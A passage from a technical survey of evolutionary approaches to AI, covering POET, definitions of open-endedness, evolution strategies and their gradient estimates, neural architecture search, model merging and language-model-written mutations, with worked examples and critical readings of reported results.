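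The test courses were ones that POET had already solved, which favours POET. The results show that POET can reach solutions that direct training misses, but not that it would solve a difficult course chosen by someone else. A stronger optimiser might also have solved the test courses through direct training. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, said that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

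### Algorithms that would generate AI

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Clune, who had worked on both MAP-Elites and POET, proposed using this kind of search to produce general AI. An AI-generating algorithm would itself discover how to do so. It would need three pillars: searching for network architectures, of which NEAT is an early example; searching for the learning algorithms that train them, which includes evolving learning rules; and generating the environments in which they learn, as POET does.

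Clune argued that if all three worked well, they should produce general AI, perhaps sooner than any other approach. The precedent is biological evolution, which produced human intelligence without a designer. But evolution had billions of years and an entire planet, and we can infer little from its success about how much computation an artificial version would need. POET's obstacle courses are also very far from an environment that would reward writing or mathematics.

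### What counts as open-ended

Wang and colleagues hoped for an "open-ended" process, one that would invent and solve problems forever. Lehman and Stanley had defined open-endedness as the continual production of novelty, and saw the weakness of that definition in their own maze. After solving the maze, novelty search could continue indefinitely by evolving robots that stop very slightly away from where earlier ones stopped.

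Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add the requirement that an observer can learn from what the system makes. The system produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or game strategies. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts predicts a later one, number T, and ℓ(t, T) is the expected error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

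- **Novelty:** for every t and every T after it, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). To an observer who stops learning, greater surprises always lie ahead.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more artifacts always improves the prediction.

A television showing random noise doesn't meet the novelty criterion, because the expected error stops rising once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of noise, each switch is a surprise, but the television doesn't meet the learnability criterion, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

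AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, meets the definition of open-endedness for expert players, who were surprised by its strategies and improved by studying them. Its successor, AlphaZero, doesn't meet it for an observer who already knows perfect play. POET meets it for a while, but Hughes and colleagues expect it to level off once its networks can handle every terrain the course generator can make. They judge that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for anyone able to model that dataset, though it may seem so to a person who can't remember all the data.

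The definition also admits some dull systems. Suppose a marker moves one unit left or right at random at each step, and the artifacts are its positions. After t steps, the best prediction of its position at step T is its current position, and the expected squared error is T − t. After 10 steps, the error is 10 for step 20 and 90 for step 100. After 15 steps, the errors fall to 5 and 85. Later positions are always harder to predict and a longer history always helps, so the marker meets both conditions even though its positions are of no interest.

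Hughes and colleagues could answer that nobody cares where the marker is. They deliberately let the observer decide what is interesting by choosing which errors count. But then the choice of error measure, rather than the two conditions, separates discovery from aimless drift. Learnability may also be too strict a condition, since human science would fail it as soon as one false paper made later results harder to predict. They suggest a weaker version in which more history only rarely makes predictions worse.

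### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI would have to make discoveries, because it would by definition do a wide range of tasks better than any person, and people keep making discoveries. They doubt that a system could learn to do this from a fixed collection of human data, because the collection mostly records finished results and because discovery means responding to what one has just found. They propose combining language models with open-ended search. The models would suggest variations and judge which ones people would find interesting, a judgement that earlier searches lacked.

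A superhuman system capable of endless discovery might still come from ordinary training on the right dataset. Hughes and colleagues accept that such a dataset could exist, and claim only that nobody is likely to collect it efficiently in advance. They also expected progress from passive data alone to level off soon. Later progress doesn't show whether they were right, because developers have also trained language models by reinforcement learning, one of the routes Hughes and colleagues recommended.

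The weakest point in the argument is their own definition of open-endedness. They note that AlphaZero stops being open-ended for an average Go player, who can't learn from its later strategies. An AI whose discoveries nobody could follow would likewise stop being open-ended for people, but it would still be superhuman. Human understanding is therefore a requirement to impose on such a system, partly for safety, because its abilities don't guarantee it.

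A search for general AI also doesn't have to be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues point out that an AI-generating algorithm built to pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a person in conversation, could stop once it succeeded.

Developers now apply the term "open-ended" to systems that modify their own code. In its 2026 announcement of a laboratory for self-improving AI, Sakana AI describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as open-ended and reports a gain of 30 percentage points on a programming benchmark. This measures progress toward a fixed goal. To test for open-endedness as Hughes and colleagues define it, researchers would need to ask programmers to predict later versions of the system and check whether studying earlier versions helped.

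## Evolution strategies at deep-learning scale (2008–2018)

POET trained its walkers with an evolution strategy that OpenAI researchers had published two years earlier. When that strategy appeared, few people expected evolution to work on large networks. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, put the supposed limit at about 10,000 weights. OpenAI's method trained far larger networks by using a population's scores to estimate a gradient.

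The mathematics came from natural evolution strategies (NES), which Daan Wierstra and colleagues introduced in 2008 and described more fully in a 2014 journal article. NES searches for a good probability distribution over candidates rather than a single good candidate. As Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues explain in *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011), a program can estimate the gradient of the distribution's average score without differentiating the score itself.

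### A gradient made from scores

Let θ be the list of weights at the centre of the cloud, and f the score. Each copy adds σε to θ, where ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the perturbation. The average score of the copies is

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)]

where E means the average over all possible ε. Its gradient follows in four steps:

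1. Call a perturbed copy z, so that z = θ + σε. The average is then an integral, J(θ) = ∫ f(z) π(z) dz, where π(z) is the probability density of drawing z. This density is a bell curve centred on θ, proportional to e^(−|z − θ|²/2σ²).
2. Moving θ changes how likely each z is, but not the score of any particular z. The derivative therefore applies only to the density: ∇J = ∫ f(z) ∇π(z) dz.
3. By the chain rule, ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this makes the integral an average again: ∇J = E[f(z) ∇log π(z)].
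4. The logarithm of the density is a constant minus |z − θ|²/2σ². Its gradient with respect to θ is (z − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ.

The result is

∇J = (1/σ) E[ε f(θ + σε)]

and it contains no derivative of f. A program estimates it by testing N copies, multiplying each perturbation by its copy's score, adding up the products and dividing by Nσ. It then moves θ a small distance in that direction.

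This works even if the score jumps. Suppose a candidate has one weight and passes a test only when that weight is above 0. The score is flat on both sides of 0, so its slope doesn't show which way to change the weight. But the average score of the copies does have a slope. With σ = 0.1, half the copies pass when θ is 0, and about 54% pass when θ is 0.01.

A worked example uses two weights, a and b, and the score f = −(a − 1)² − (b + 0.5)², which is highest at a = 1 and b = −0.5. The search starts at (0, 0), where calculus gives a gradient of (2, −1), and uses σ = 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, the four perturbations are two chosen directions and their opposites instead of random draws.

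| Perturbation ε | Point tested | Score f | ε times f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | −1.17 | (−1.17, −1.17) |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −1.37 | (1.37, 1.37) |
| (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.97 | (−0.97, 0.97) |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −1.57 | (1.57, −1.57) |

The last column adds up to (0.8, −0.4). Dividing by Nσ, which is 0.4, gives (2, −1), the true gradient. A step one-tenth that size leads to (0.2, −0.1) and raises the score from −1.25 to −0.80.

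The match is exact because the score is quadratic and the two perpendicular directions cover both dimensions. With only the first two rows, the estimate would be (1, 1). A small step that way would still improve the score, but it would move b in the wrong direction. Each pair of tests measures the slope along only one line, and a network with a million weights has far more directions than any population can cover.

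### OpenAI's version

Full NES also adjusts σ, the spread of the cloud. Wierstra and colleagues found that the plain gradient is unstable here because the updates grow as σ shrinks, so the search overshoots as it nears an optimum. They corrected this with the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution of candidates. Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit from adapting σ during training, so they held it constant and moved only the centre, which gives the short formula above.

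OpenAI's main contribution was to run this formula on many machines. Combining gradients from many machines normally means sending one number per weight, or about 4 megabytes for a million weights at four bytes each. OpenAI's workers shared their random seeds, so they only had to send scores. After each episode (one complete game or trial), every worker regenerated all the perturbations from the seeds and computed the same update, which kept their weights identical without sending them.

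Regenerating the perturbations takes some computation, so each worker stored a large table of random numbers and read its perturbations from random places in it. Perturbations could then overlap, but Salimans and colleagues found that this caused no problems in practice.

They also made the estimates less noisy with mirrored sampling, which tests every perturbation together with its opposite, as in the worked example. If all copies score around 1,000, most of each product of ε and f comes from that shared score rather than from differences between copies. In a mirrored pair the shared part cancels, so only the difference between the two scores affects the estimate.

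Salimans and colleagues then replaced scores with ranks. Suppose five copies score 10, 12, 15, 20 and 900. Their ranks, scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, are −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so the copy that scored 900 can't determine the whole update. Salimans and colleagues report that ranking also made the search less likely to settle in a local optimum early in training. The drawback is that a copy that scores far above the rest counts no more than one that narrowly comes first.

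The method was brittle at first. In some Atari games, a randomly perturbed network tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, so its score provided little information. Salimans and colleagues fixed this with virtual batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using a set of example inputs chosen at the start. The networks then reacted to small differences in the image and tried a wider range of actions.

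### Faster training, at a price in data

On 51 Atari games, the evolution strategy scored higher than A3C's published results on 23 and lower on 28. Training took about an hour per game on 720 processors, compared with a day for A3C. The total computation was about the same, because the evolution strategy used more game frames but needed no backward passes.

The speed-up was clearest on the simulated humanoid. Training it to walk took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. That is about 66 times faster with 80 times as many cores.

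On six simpler robot tasks, Salimans and colleagues measured how much simulated experience their evolution strategy needed to match TRPO, a gradient-based method. It needed 7.9 times as much as TRPO for a two-legged walker and 6.9 times as much for a hopping robot, but only 0.6 times as much for a running robot and 0.3 times as much for a swimming one.

They also varied how often the network chose an action in the game Pong, from every frame to every fourth frame. Choosing more often means more decisions per episode, which adds noise to many gradient methods. The evolution strategy learned at about the same speed in all four settings, taking around 100 updates in each.

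### How much of the true gradient it finds

In December 2017, three papers from Uber AI Labs, all co-authored by Clune and Stanley, examined why this worked. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 3,274,634 weights to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, because the true gradient is available for comparison on this problem. At every step they computed the gradient both by backpropagation and by the evolution strategy with 10,000 copies, then measured the correlation between the two, which is 100% for identical directions and 0% for unrelated ones.

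The correlation was 3.9%. The true gradients on two different random batches of 50 images correlated at only 39% with each other. After 2,000 steps, the evolution strategy still recognized 96.99% of the test digits, compared with 98.69% for ordinary gradient training.

The correlation is low because the method samples far fewer directions than the space has dimensions. With M random directions in d dimensions, the correlation should be about √(M/(M + d)). Assuming that the 10,000 copies formed 5,000 mirrored pairs, as in OpenAI's method, this gives 3.9%, the measured value. Such an estimate can still train a network because the other components of each step are random and largely cancel over many steps, while the small correct component adds up.

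Zhang and colleagues tested this account by adding random noise to the true gradient until its correlation with the original also fell to 3.9%. Training with the noisy gradient gave an almost identical learning curve, including the small ups and downs. They could therefore use noisy gradients to predict how accurate the estimate would have to be to match the true gradient's performance, without running enormous populations. At a correlation of 20%, the noisy gradient reached 98.99% accuracy after 40,000 steps and the true gradient reached 99.11%, a result they regarded as equivalent. Reaching a correlation of 20% took about 274,000 copies per step.

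That is very inefficient when backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one pass, and Zhang and colleagues don't recommend it for labeled data. Their argument is about reinforcement learning, where gradient methods also rely on noisy estimates and lose much of their advantage. They caution that results on digits may not carry over to other problems. They also used a very small σ of 0.002, which makes the evolution strategy behave almost like ordinary gradient training. Noisy tasks require a larger σ, which makes the difference between J and f matter more.

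### Why the search prefers sturdy networks

With a larger σ, the evolution strategy searches for a centre whose whole neighbourhood scores well. For example, a hypothetical landscape with a single weight might have two bell-shaped peaks, one with a height of 10 and a width of 0.01, and the other with a height of 8 and a width of 1. The average score of a cloud of samples centred on each peak is then easy to calculate.

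| σ | Average score on the narrow peak | Average score on the broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 8.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 7.96 |

The narrow peak is better when σ is small, but when σ is large, most of the perturbed copies land outside it, so the search moves toward the broad peak even though its highest point is lower.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed this effect on several two-dimensional landscapes. In one, the score rises along a path that steadily narrows. A method that follows the slope at a single point reaches the end of the path, but the evolution strategy with a large σ stops when too many copies fall off the sides. In a doughnut-shaped landscape, the centre of the cloud settles in the hole, where the score is zero, because the copies around it land on the high ring.

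The wide cloud can also be an advantage. In another landscape, a flat gap with a score of zero separates two good regions. A wide cloud crosses the gap because some copies land on the far side and score well. When Lehman and colleagues removed the far side, the cloud stayed where it was. Gradient ascent with momentum, which keeps moving in directions that helped before, also crossed the gap, but it continued into the region of zero score when the far side was removed.

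To test whether the preference matters in a real network, they trained humanoid controllers with about 167,000 weights using the evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO. They took ten networks from each method, all scoring about 6,000, and tested 1,000 perturbed copies of each. The networks trained with the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than the others.

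The perturbations were the same size as those used to train the evolution strategy, σ = 0.02, which favoured its networks. The genetic algorithm had used mutations about a ninth as large, because larger ones made its search collapse. But the genetic algorithm's networks were still less robust than the evolution strategy's when the perturbations matched the smaller mutations, so perturbation size doesn't explain the whole difference. TRPO's networks were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's, which is more puzzling because TRPO never perturbs weights at random.

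The effect depends on keeping σ fixed, because a search that can adjust its own spread may shrink the cloud until it fits on a narrow peak. Network size also matters. Sarkar and colleagues later proved that, for a broad class of scores, the evolution strategy's update approaches the ordinary derivative as networks grow if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of weights.

Tolerance to changed weights is a narrow property, but it may let a network be stored at lower numerical precision, since small rounding errors would do little harm. Lehman and colleagues also speculated that such networks might cope better with noisy surroundings or new opponents, but they didn't test this.

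### A plain genetic algorithm with four million weights

Results from an evolution strategy that estimates gradients don't show whether evolution would work at this scale without gradients. Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues tested this with their genetic algorithm. For Atari, it used 1,000 networks per generation and selected the best 20 as parents.

Storing each network as a list of seeds kept such a population manageable. A network from generation 500 is stored as one seed for its starting weights and 500 for its mutations. At 28 bits per seed, that is about 1,750 bytes, compared with 16 megabytes for four million weights at four bytes each. A machine rebuilds the network by repeating the mutations in order.

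Of 13 Atari games, A3C scored highest on four, and DQN, the evolution strategy and the genetic algorithm each scored highest on three. Such and colleagues also tested random search, which generates networks without selection until it has used the same number of frames, then keeps the best one. The table shows five of the games.

| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategy | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
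|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |

Random search beat DQN on three of the 13 games, beat the evolution strategy on three, and beat A3C on six. Not all of its successes were flukes. In Frostbite, the player has to jump between moving rows of ice to build an igloo and enter it. One random network did this repeatedly and scored 3,620, and its median score from 200 different starting conditions was 3,170.

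The genetic algorithm beat random search on every game, significantly on nine, so selection helped. But if random search can find a good player among networks with four million weights, the number of weights is a poor measure of how hard the problem is. Success on such games is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle problems where many weights have to be right at once. Such and colleagues call their comparisons preliminary because they could not do enough runs to tell whether the methods differ significantly on each game.

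The humanoid was much harder for the genetic algorithm, which needed about 1,500 generations to pass a score of 6,000, while the evolution strategy needed about 100 updates. Each generation also took more computation than an update. For the networks in their robustness test, Lehman and colleagues counted 62.5 million trial runs for the genetic algorithm and one million for the evolution strategy. Combining information from all the copies evidently helped greatly on this task, though Such and colleagues could not explain why the gap was so large.

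In a maze, by contrast, the genetic algorithm got further than the evolution strategy. Such and colleagues rebuilt the hard maze from the novelty search experiments and gave the network an overhead image of it as input. In eight of ten runs, the evolution strategy got stuck near a narrow corridor early in the maze. They attribute this to averaging across copies of the network. Some copies got further along the corridor, but others hit the walls, so moving the centre forward would have lowered the average. The genetic algorithm could keep the best copy even when others crashed. It passed the corridor but got stuck in a dead end near the goal, as fitness-based search had done years before. It reached the goal when it selected for novelty instead of reward, using a network of more than four million weights.

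### The belief that large models were out of reach

By 2018 researchers had good reasons to think that evolution strategies needed thousands of copies of a network per update. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code that Salimans and colleagues released used 10,000, and Such and colleagues wrote that large numbers were necessary for healthy optimization. Sarkar and colleagues give a lower figure, 1,440, for OpenAI's largest population.

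By the geometric formula above, a model with a billion weights would need about three million copies per update to reach the same 3.9% correlation. Zhang and colleagues needed about 90 seconds on one processor to combine the perturbations from 10,000 copies of their digit network. At the same rate, a billion weights would take more than seven hours per update, not counting the time to test the copies.

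Zhang and colleagues saved some of this time by perturbing only 5,000 weights in each copy, which cut combining to 1.4 seconds. They needed five times as many copies to reach the same accuracy, but with enough machines the whole run was faster.

Salimans and colleagues had already addressed a more basic objection in OpenAI's paper. They acknowledged that the method resembles measuring slopes one direction at a time, which suggests it should scale badly as the number of weights grows, and that theory confirms this for difficult problems in general. But they argued that scaling depends on how many directions affect the score. Duplicating every input to a simple model doubles its weights without making the problem harder, and the evolution strategy behaves as before once the noise and step size are scaled to match. In their Atari experiments, larger networks did slightly better than smaller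 ones.

The three-million figure assumes the search must recover the gradient equally well in every direction. If only a few directions affect the score, a much smaller population could be enough, however many weights the model has. The largest networks in these experiments had only a few million weights, so the experiments could not show whether this holds for models with billions.

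## Evolving architectures and learning algorithms (2017–2026)

Backpropagation adjusts the weights of a network whose design is already fixed. It offers no direct way to choose whether a layer should average its inputs or take their maximum, because these are discrete options with no gradient between them. Neural architecture search, the automated search for network designs, can use evolution to make such choices and gradient descent to train the weights. Each trained network is then scored on examples kept out of its training data.

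In 2017 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved image classifiers, starting from very simple networks that evolution could extend freely. Their best network reached 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but hand-designed networks still did better.

### A search space made of cells

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, then searched a much narrower space, which other researchers had designed for use with reinforcement learning. Every network in it is a stack of modules called cells. "Normal" cells keep the image the same size and "reduction" cells shrink it. All cells of the same type share one design, so evolution has only two small modules to design.

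Each cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and performs five steps. Each step takes two of the available signals, applies an operation to each, and adds the results to make a new signal that later steps can use. There are eight operations, mostly convolutions of various sizes, average pooling and max pooling. A mutation changes either a signal that a step uses or an operation.

The first step involves two choices, each pairing one of two signals with one of eight operations, which gives (2 × 8)² possibilities. By the fifth step, there are six signals to choose from. Multiplying the possibilities for every step in both cells gives about 3 × 10²⁹ genomes, although many of them describe equivalent networks.

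Real and colleagues trained 20,000 small networks per search. This took 450 graphics processors about seven days, or nearly four hours of processor time per network.

### Discarding the oldest

Their algorithm, regularized evolution, works as follows:

1. Train 100 random designs and record their accuracy.
2. Draw 25 networks at random from the population.
3. Copy the design of the most accurate one and mutate the copy.
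4. Train the new network from scratch and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest network, however accurate it is.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then return the most accurate network trained at any point.

The usual version of this algorithm removes the worst network in the sample instead of the oldest in the population. The difference matters because training is noisy. Suppose a design averages 90% accuracy but happens to reach 93% the first time it is trained, while the best of the others reach 92%. With these settings, each network has a 22% chance of being sampled, so the 93% network becomes the parent in about 22 of every 100 cycles. If the program removes only the worst network in each sample, the 93% network can remain the most frequent parent for thousands of cycles.

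Removal by age eliminates the network after 100 cycles. Its design can survive only through descendants, which must train from scratch and will probably score around 90%, so the design loses its advantage. Real and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. In smaller experiments, removal by age usually gave better results, including on an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noisy scores.

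### Reinforcement learning and random search

The study compared evolution with random search and with reinforcement learning, in which a second network proposes designs and learns from their accuracy. Each method ran five times in the same search space with the same training code. Evolution improved fastest early on, but reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy by the end. Random search did worse than both. Evolution's networks needed less computation to run than those found by reinforcement learning.

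The best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, had an error of 3.34% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41% for the best design from the original reinforcement learning study at about the same size. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the two were almost equal, at 82.8% and 82.7% accuracy. Real and colleagues then enlarged AmoebaNet-A by hand to 469 million parameters, and it set a record of 83.9%. Because of this manual enlargement, the record is weak evidence of how well evolution searches.

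Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, argued that researchers had been comparing their methods with weak versions of random search. They tested two stronger versions. The first starts training hundreds of random designs and repeatedly keeps the best quarter for longer training. The second trains one set of weights shared by all designs, activating a random design at each step. It then uses these weights to score thousands of random designs with little compute, and trains only the best from scratch.

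The table compares these with DARTS, a leading method that mixes all the operations in adjustable proportions so that gradient descent can choose among them. The second test is next-word prediction on Penn Treebank, a collection of text. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Search method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random search | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search, stopping early | 3.03% | 56.4 |
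| Random search, shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, rerun | 2.78% | 55.9 |

The gap between the last two rows is smaller than the variation between runs. Li and Talwalkar repeated random search with shared weights on Penn Treebank and got a perplexity of 56.5. None of the 12 recent architecture search papers they examined provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

The earlier random search tried only 24 designs on CIFAR-10, and the one it selected still classified almost 97% of the images correctly. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the search space and the training procedure, which people had designed, while the search contributed about half a percentage point. Li and Talwalkar did not test evolution in this space, so the controlled comparison by Real and colleagues is still evidence that selection beats random sampling when both methods train every candidate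 in the same way.

### Transformers and learning algorithms

In 2019, David So and colleagues at Google used evolution to modify the transformer. They included the human-designed transformer in the first population, which worked better than starting from random designs. To save computation, they trained each candidate briefly and continued training only those that scored above a threshold. The resulting Evolved Transformer matched the translation quality of the original large transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters.

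Two years later, So and colleagues again started from the human design, but searched at a lower level, over the basic operations in the program that defines a transformer. Most of the improvement in the resulting model, Primer, came from squaring the output of a common activation function and adding a small convolution inside the attention layers. At 500 million parameters, Primer matched the quality of a standard design with about a quarter of the training computation. Both changes are short enough to copy into another model, which makes them easier to check than an elaborate evolved cell.

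Real, So and two colleagues gave the search much less to start with in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). Each candidate is a whole learning algorithm, made of three short functions that set up its memory, make predictions and learn from examples. All three start empty, and mutations insert, delete or change simple mathematical operations such as adding vectors or multiplying matrices. Good programs are extremely rare in this space, about one in 10¹² candidates for some simple problems.

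Regularized evolution nevertheless discovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. On a simplified, two-class version of CIFAR-10, the best evolved algorithm reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. When the search started from a working algorithm instead, evolution adapted it to the task. With little training data, for example, it produced something similar to dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training.

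The search contributed more here than in the earlier studies because nobody supplied layers or backpropagation, though people still chose the operations, the division into three functions and the tasks. The tasks had to be tiny so that the program could test a huge number of candidates. The 84.1% is far below what ordinary image classifiers achieve.

### Merging trained models

Evolution can also build a model without any further gradient training. Model merging combines existing models, for example by averaging their weights, but people had mostly chosen the proportions by intuition. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI automated the choice in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). They searched for the proportions in which to mix the models' weights at each layer. They also searched for the order in which data should pass through layers taken from different models,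 leaving the weights unchanged.

"Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes" (Akiba et al., 2024) used CMA-ES to merge a Japanese language model with two English models trained for mathematics, and tested the merged models on maths problems in Japanese. The three original models solved 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0% of the problems. Changing only the path that data takes through the models' layers gave 36.4%, mixing only their weights gave 52.0%, and doing both gave 55.2%.

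The merged model's abilities in Japanese and mathematics both came from earlier training by others. Evolutionary search found a way to combine them, and other search methods may do this with less computation. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimization has produced competitive merges with far fewer evaluations, especially when only the mixing proportions vary. Bayesian optimization builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings and uses it to choose which settings to test next.

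### Checking the gain from ASI-Evolve

In the newest systems, a language model writes each new candidate, replacing random mutation. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applied one such system to network designs, training data and learning algorithms. Before writing a candidate, the agent receives notes from published research and from its own earlier experiments. After each experiment, it analyzes the results and stores the lessons.

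The network designs are forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every word with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention uses a fixed-size memory instead. The agent started from DeltaNet, a human design, and tested 1,773 variants at 20 million parameters. About 150 moved on to tests at 340 million, and five to a final test at 1.3 billion. The table shows average accuracy in that final test for three human designs and the two best evolved ones.

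| Design | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| HierGateNet (evolved) | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet (evolved) | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

Xu and colleagues report that their best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. Both figures match the last column. But the design gained 1.52 points on the tests that had guided the search and only 0.25 on the new ones.

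The table gives one score per model with no measure of spread, and a single test can shift these averages considerably. Gated DeltaNet, designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, finished behind it mainly because it scored 6.6 points lower on a set of yes-or-no questions. This lowered its average by 0.47 points, which is more than Mamba2's gain.

The five evolved finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory, according to *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where the architecture results first appeared. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the evolved ones had more computing time. The two papers report identical scores, but the earlier one gives the amount of text as 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the later one as 100 billion. The text came from a dataset sample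 named for its 100 billion tokens, which may have caused the discrepancy.

The researchers had a language model classify the source of each design idea. It attributed 51.7% of the ideas to the notes on about 100 human papers and 38.2% to the system's own experiments, and it classified the remaining 10.1% as original. Among the 105 most successful designs, the share of original ideas was lower, at 6.6%, and the share from experiments was higher, at 44.8%. The language model's guesses are rough evidence, but they suggest that the system mostly recombined and tested published ideas.

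For training data, the agent wrote rules for cleaning web text. It scored each set of rules by having a language model rate 50 cleaned documents, which avoided training a network for every candidate. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.13 on 18 tests, compared with 40.17 when trained on the original text. Four multiple-choice tests account for 88% of this gain, and the model trained on the original text scored close to chance on all four. The model may have learned more facts from the cleaned text, or it may mainly have become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

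The third search modified GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a gradient-based reinforcement learning method for language models. GRPO generates several answers to a question and favours those that score above the group's average. One evolved variant compares each answer with every other answer and limits the influence of large differences. The best variant raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20% to 31.67%. The test had only 30 problems, so this gain equals 3.5 more correct answers. On a set of 500 problems, the gain was 3.6 percentage points, or 18 more correct answers.

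### The same search at equal cost

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, accounted for how much computation each design needed. They gave every design the same total computation, so those that needed more per token trained on less text, and rejected any that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as Gated DeltaNet-2, the human design the search started from. Sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with background notes from a different scientific field, proposed the changes. The search was limited to 80 proposals, of which 63 led to a trained network.

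The winning design adds a second, simpler memory and updates it before the main one. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category, with common-sense accuracy rising from 52.65% to 54.53%. It led the best of three human designs in each category by 0.63 points on common sense, 0.43 on finding facts hidden in artificial text and 0.24 on retrieval from real documents. At 150 million parameters, the size used in the search, the lead on hidden facts had been almost four points.

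Liu and colleagues also tested how the team's organization affected the search. On a combined measure of improvement, the full team's best design scored 1.04. The best score fell to 0.76 when the copies took turns instead of the most successful ones getting more chances, to 0.56 without their private notes, and to 0.54 without the scientific backgrounds. Each version was searched only once, so luck could explain some of these differences.

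The winning design combined human and machine contributions. One copy took the idea of a second memory from a published paper, and others refined it. One of their revisions predicted text better but made retrieval worse. Another copy used that result to reconsider which memory should learn first, and reversing the order produced the final design.

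## Language models that write the mutations (2022–2026)

AutoML-Zero had to test huge numbers of candidates because random edits to a program rarely help. A small random change to a weight usually changes a network's behaviour only slightly, but renaming one variable can stop a program from running. ASI-Evolve and other recent systems avoid most of this waste by having a language model write the edits.

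Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Evolution through Large Models*. They used a model trained on code changes from GitHub, each paired with the short message its author wrote to describe it. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model writes a change that a programmer might make.

They first compared it with random mutation on a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by 2. They broke the function in up to five places, by misnaming the four variables and changing the 2 to a 3, and asked for a repair in a single mutation. If a random mutation had a 1 in 100 chance of repairing any one bug, it would have a 1 in ten billion chance of repairing all five at once. In the experiment, random mutation never repaired all five bugs in 100,000 attempts. The language model did, although it had only 300 million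 parameters.

The model had probably seen similar functions in training, so the main experiment used programs it could not have seen. Each program builds a Sodaracer, a simulated two-dimensional robot made of point masses and springs. The program is an indirect encoding because one loop can add many similar parts. Lehman and colleagues ran MAP-Elites on a grid of 1,728 combinations of height, width and mass. Each run started from one crude hand-written robot and tested about a million programs. The search filled most or all of the grid from nearly every starting robot.

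They then retrained the model on the edits that the search had kept in the grid, and later searches improved greatly. CMA-ES also learns from its successful mutations, but only which numbers to change together. A language model can learn which kinds of edit tend to work in a new domain.

Language models can also perform crossover. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) describes a method that puts several parent programs in the prompt and has the model write a similar one. The method needs no equivalent of NEAT's innovation numbers because it doesn't have to match the parents' parts one by one. In tests on Sodaracers with up to three parents, the search generally did better with more parents.

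Language models that can write valid code cannot always improve it. *Satori-SWE* (2025) reports that models trained in the usual way to fix software bugs struggled to refine an existing fix. Systems that use language models to write mutations therefore still need selection to separate useful edits from merely plausible ones.

### FunSearch

Language models sometimes produce confident but false statements, which makes them unreliable for finding new mathematics on their own. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a method that addresses this by working on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

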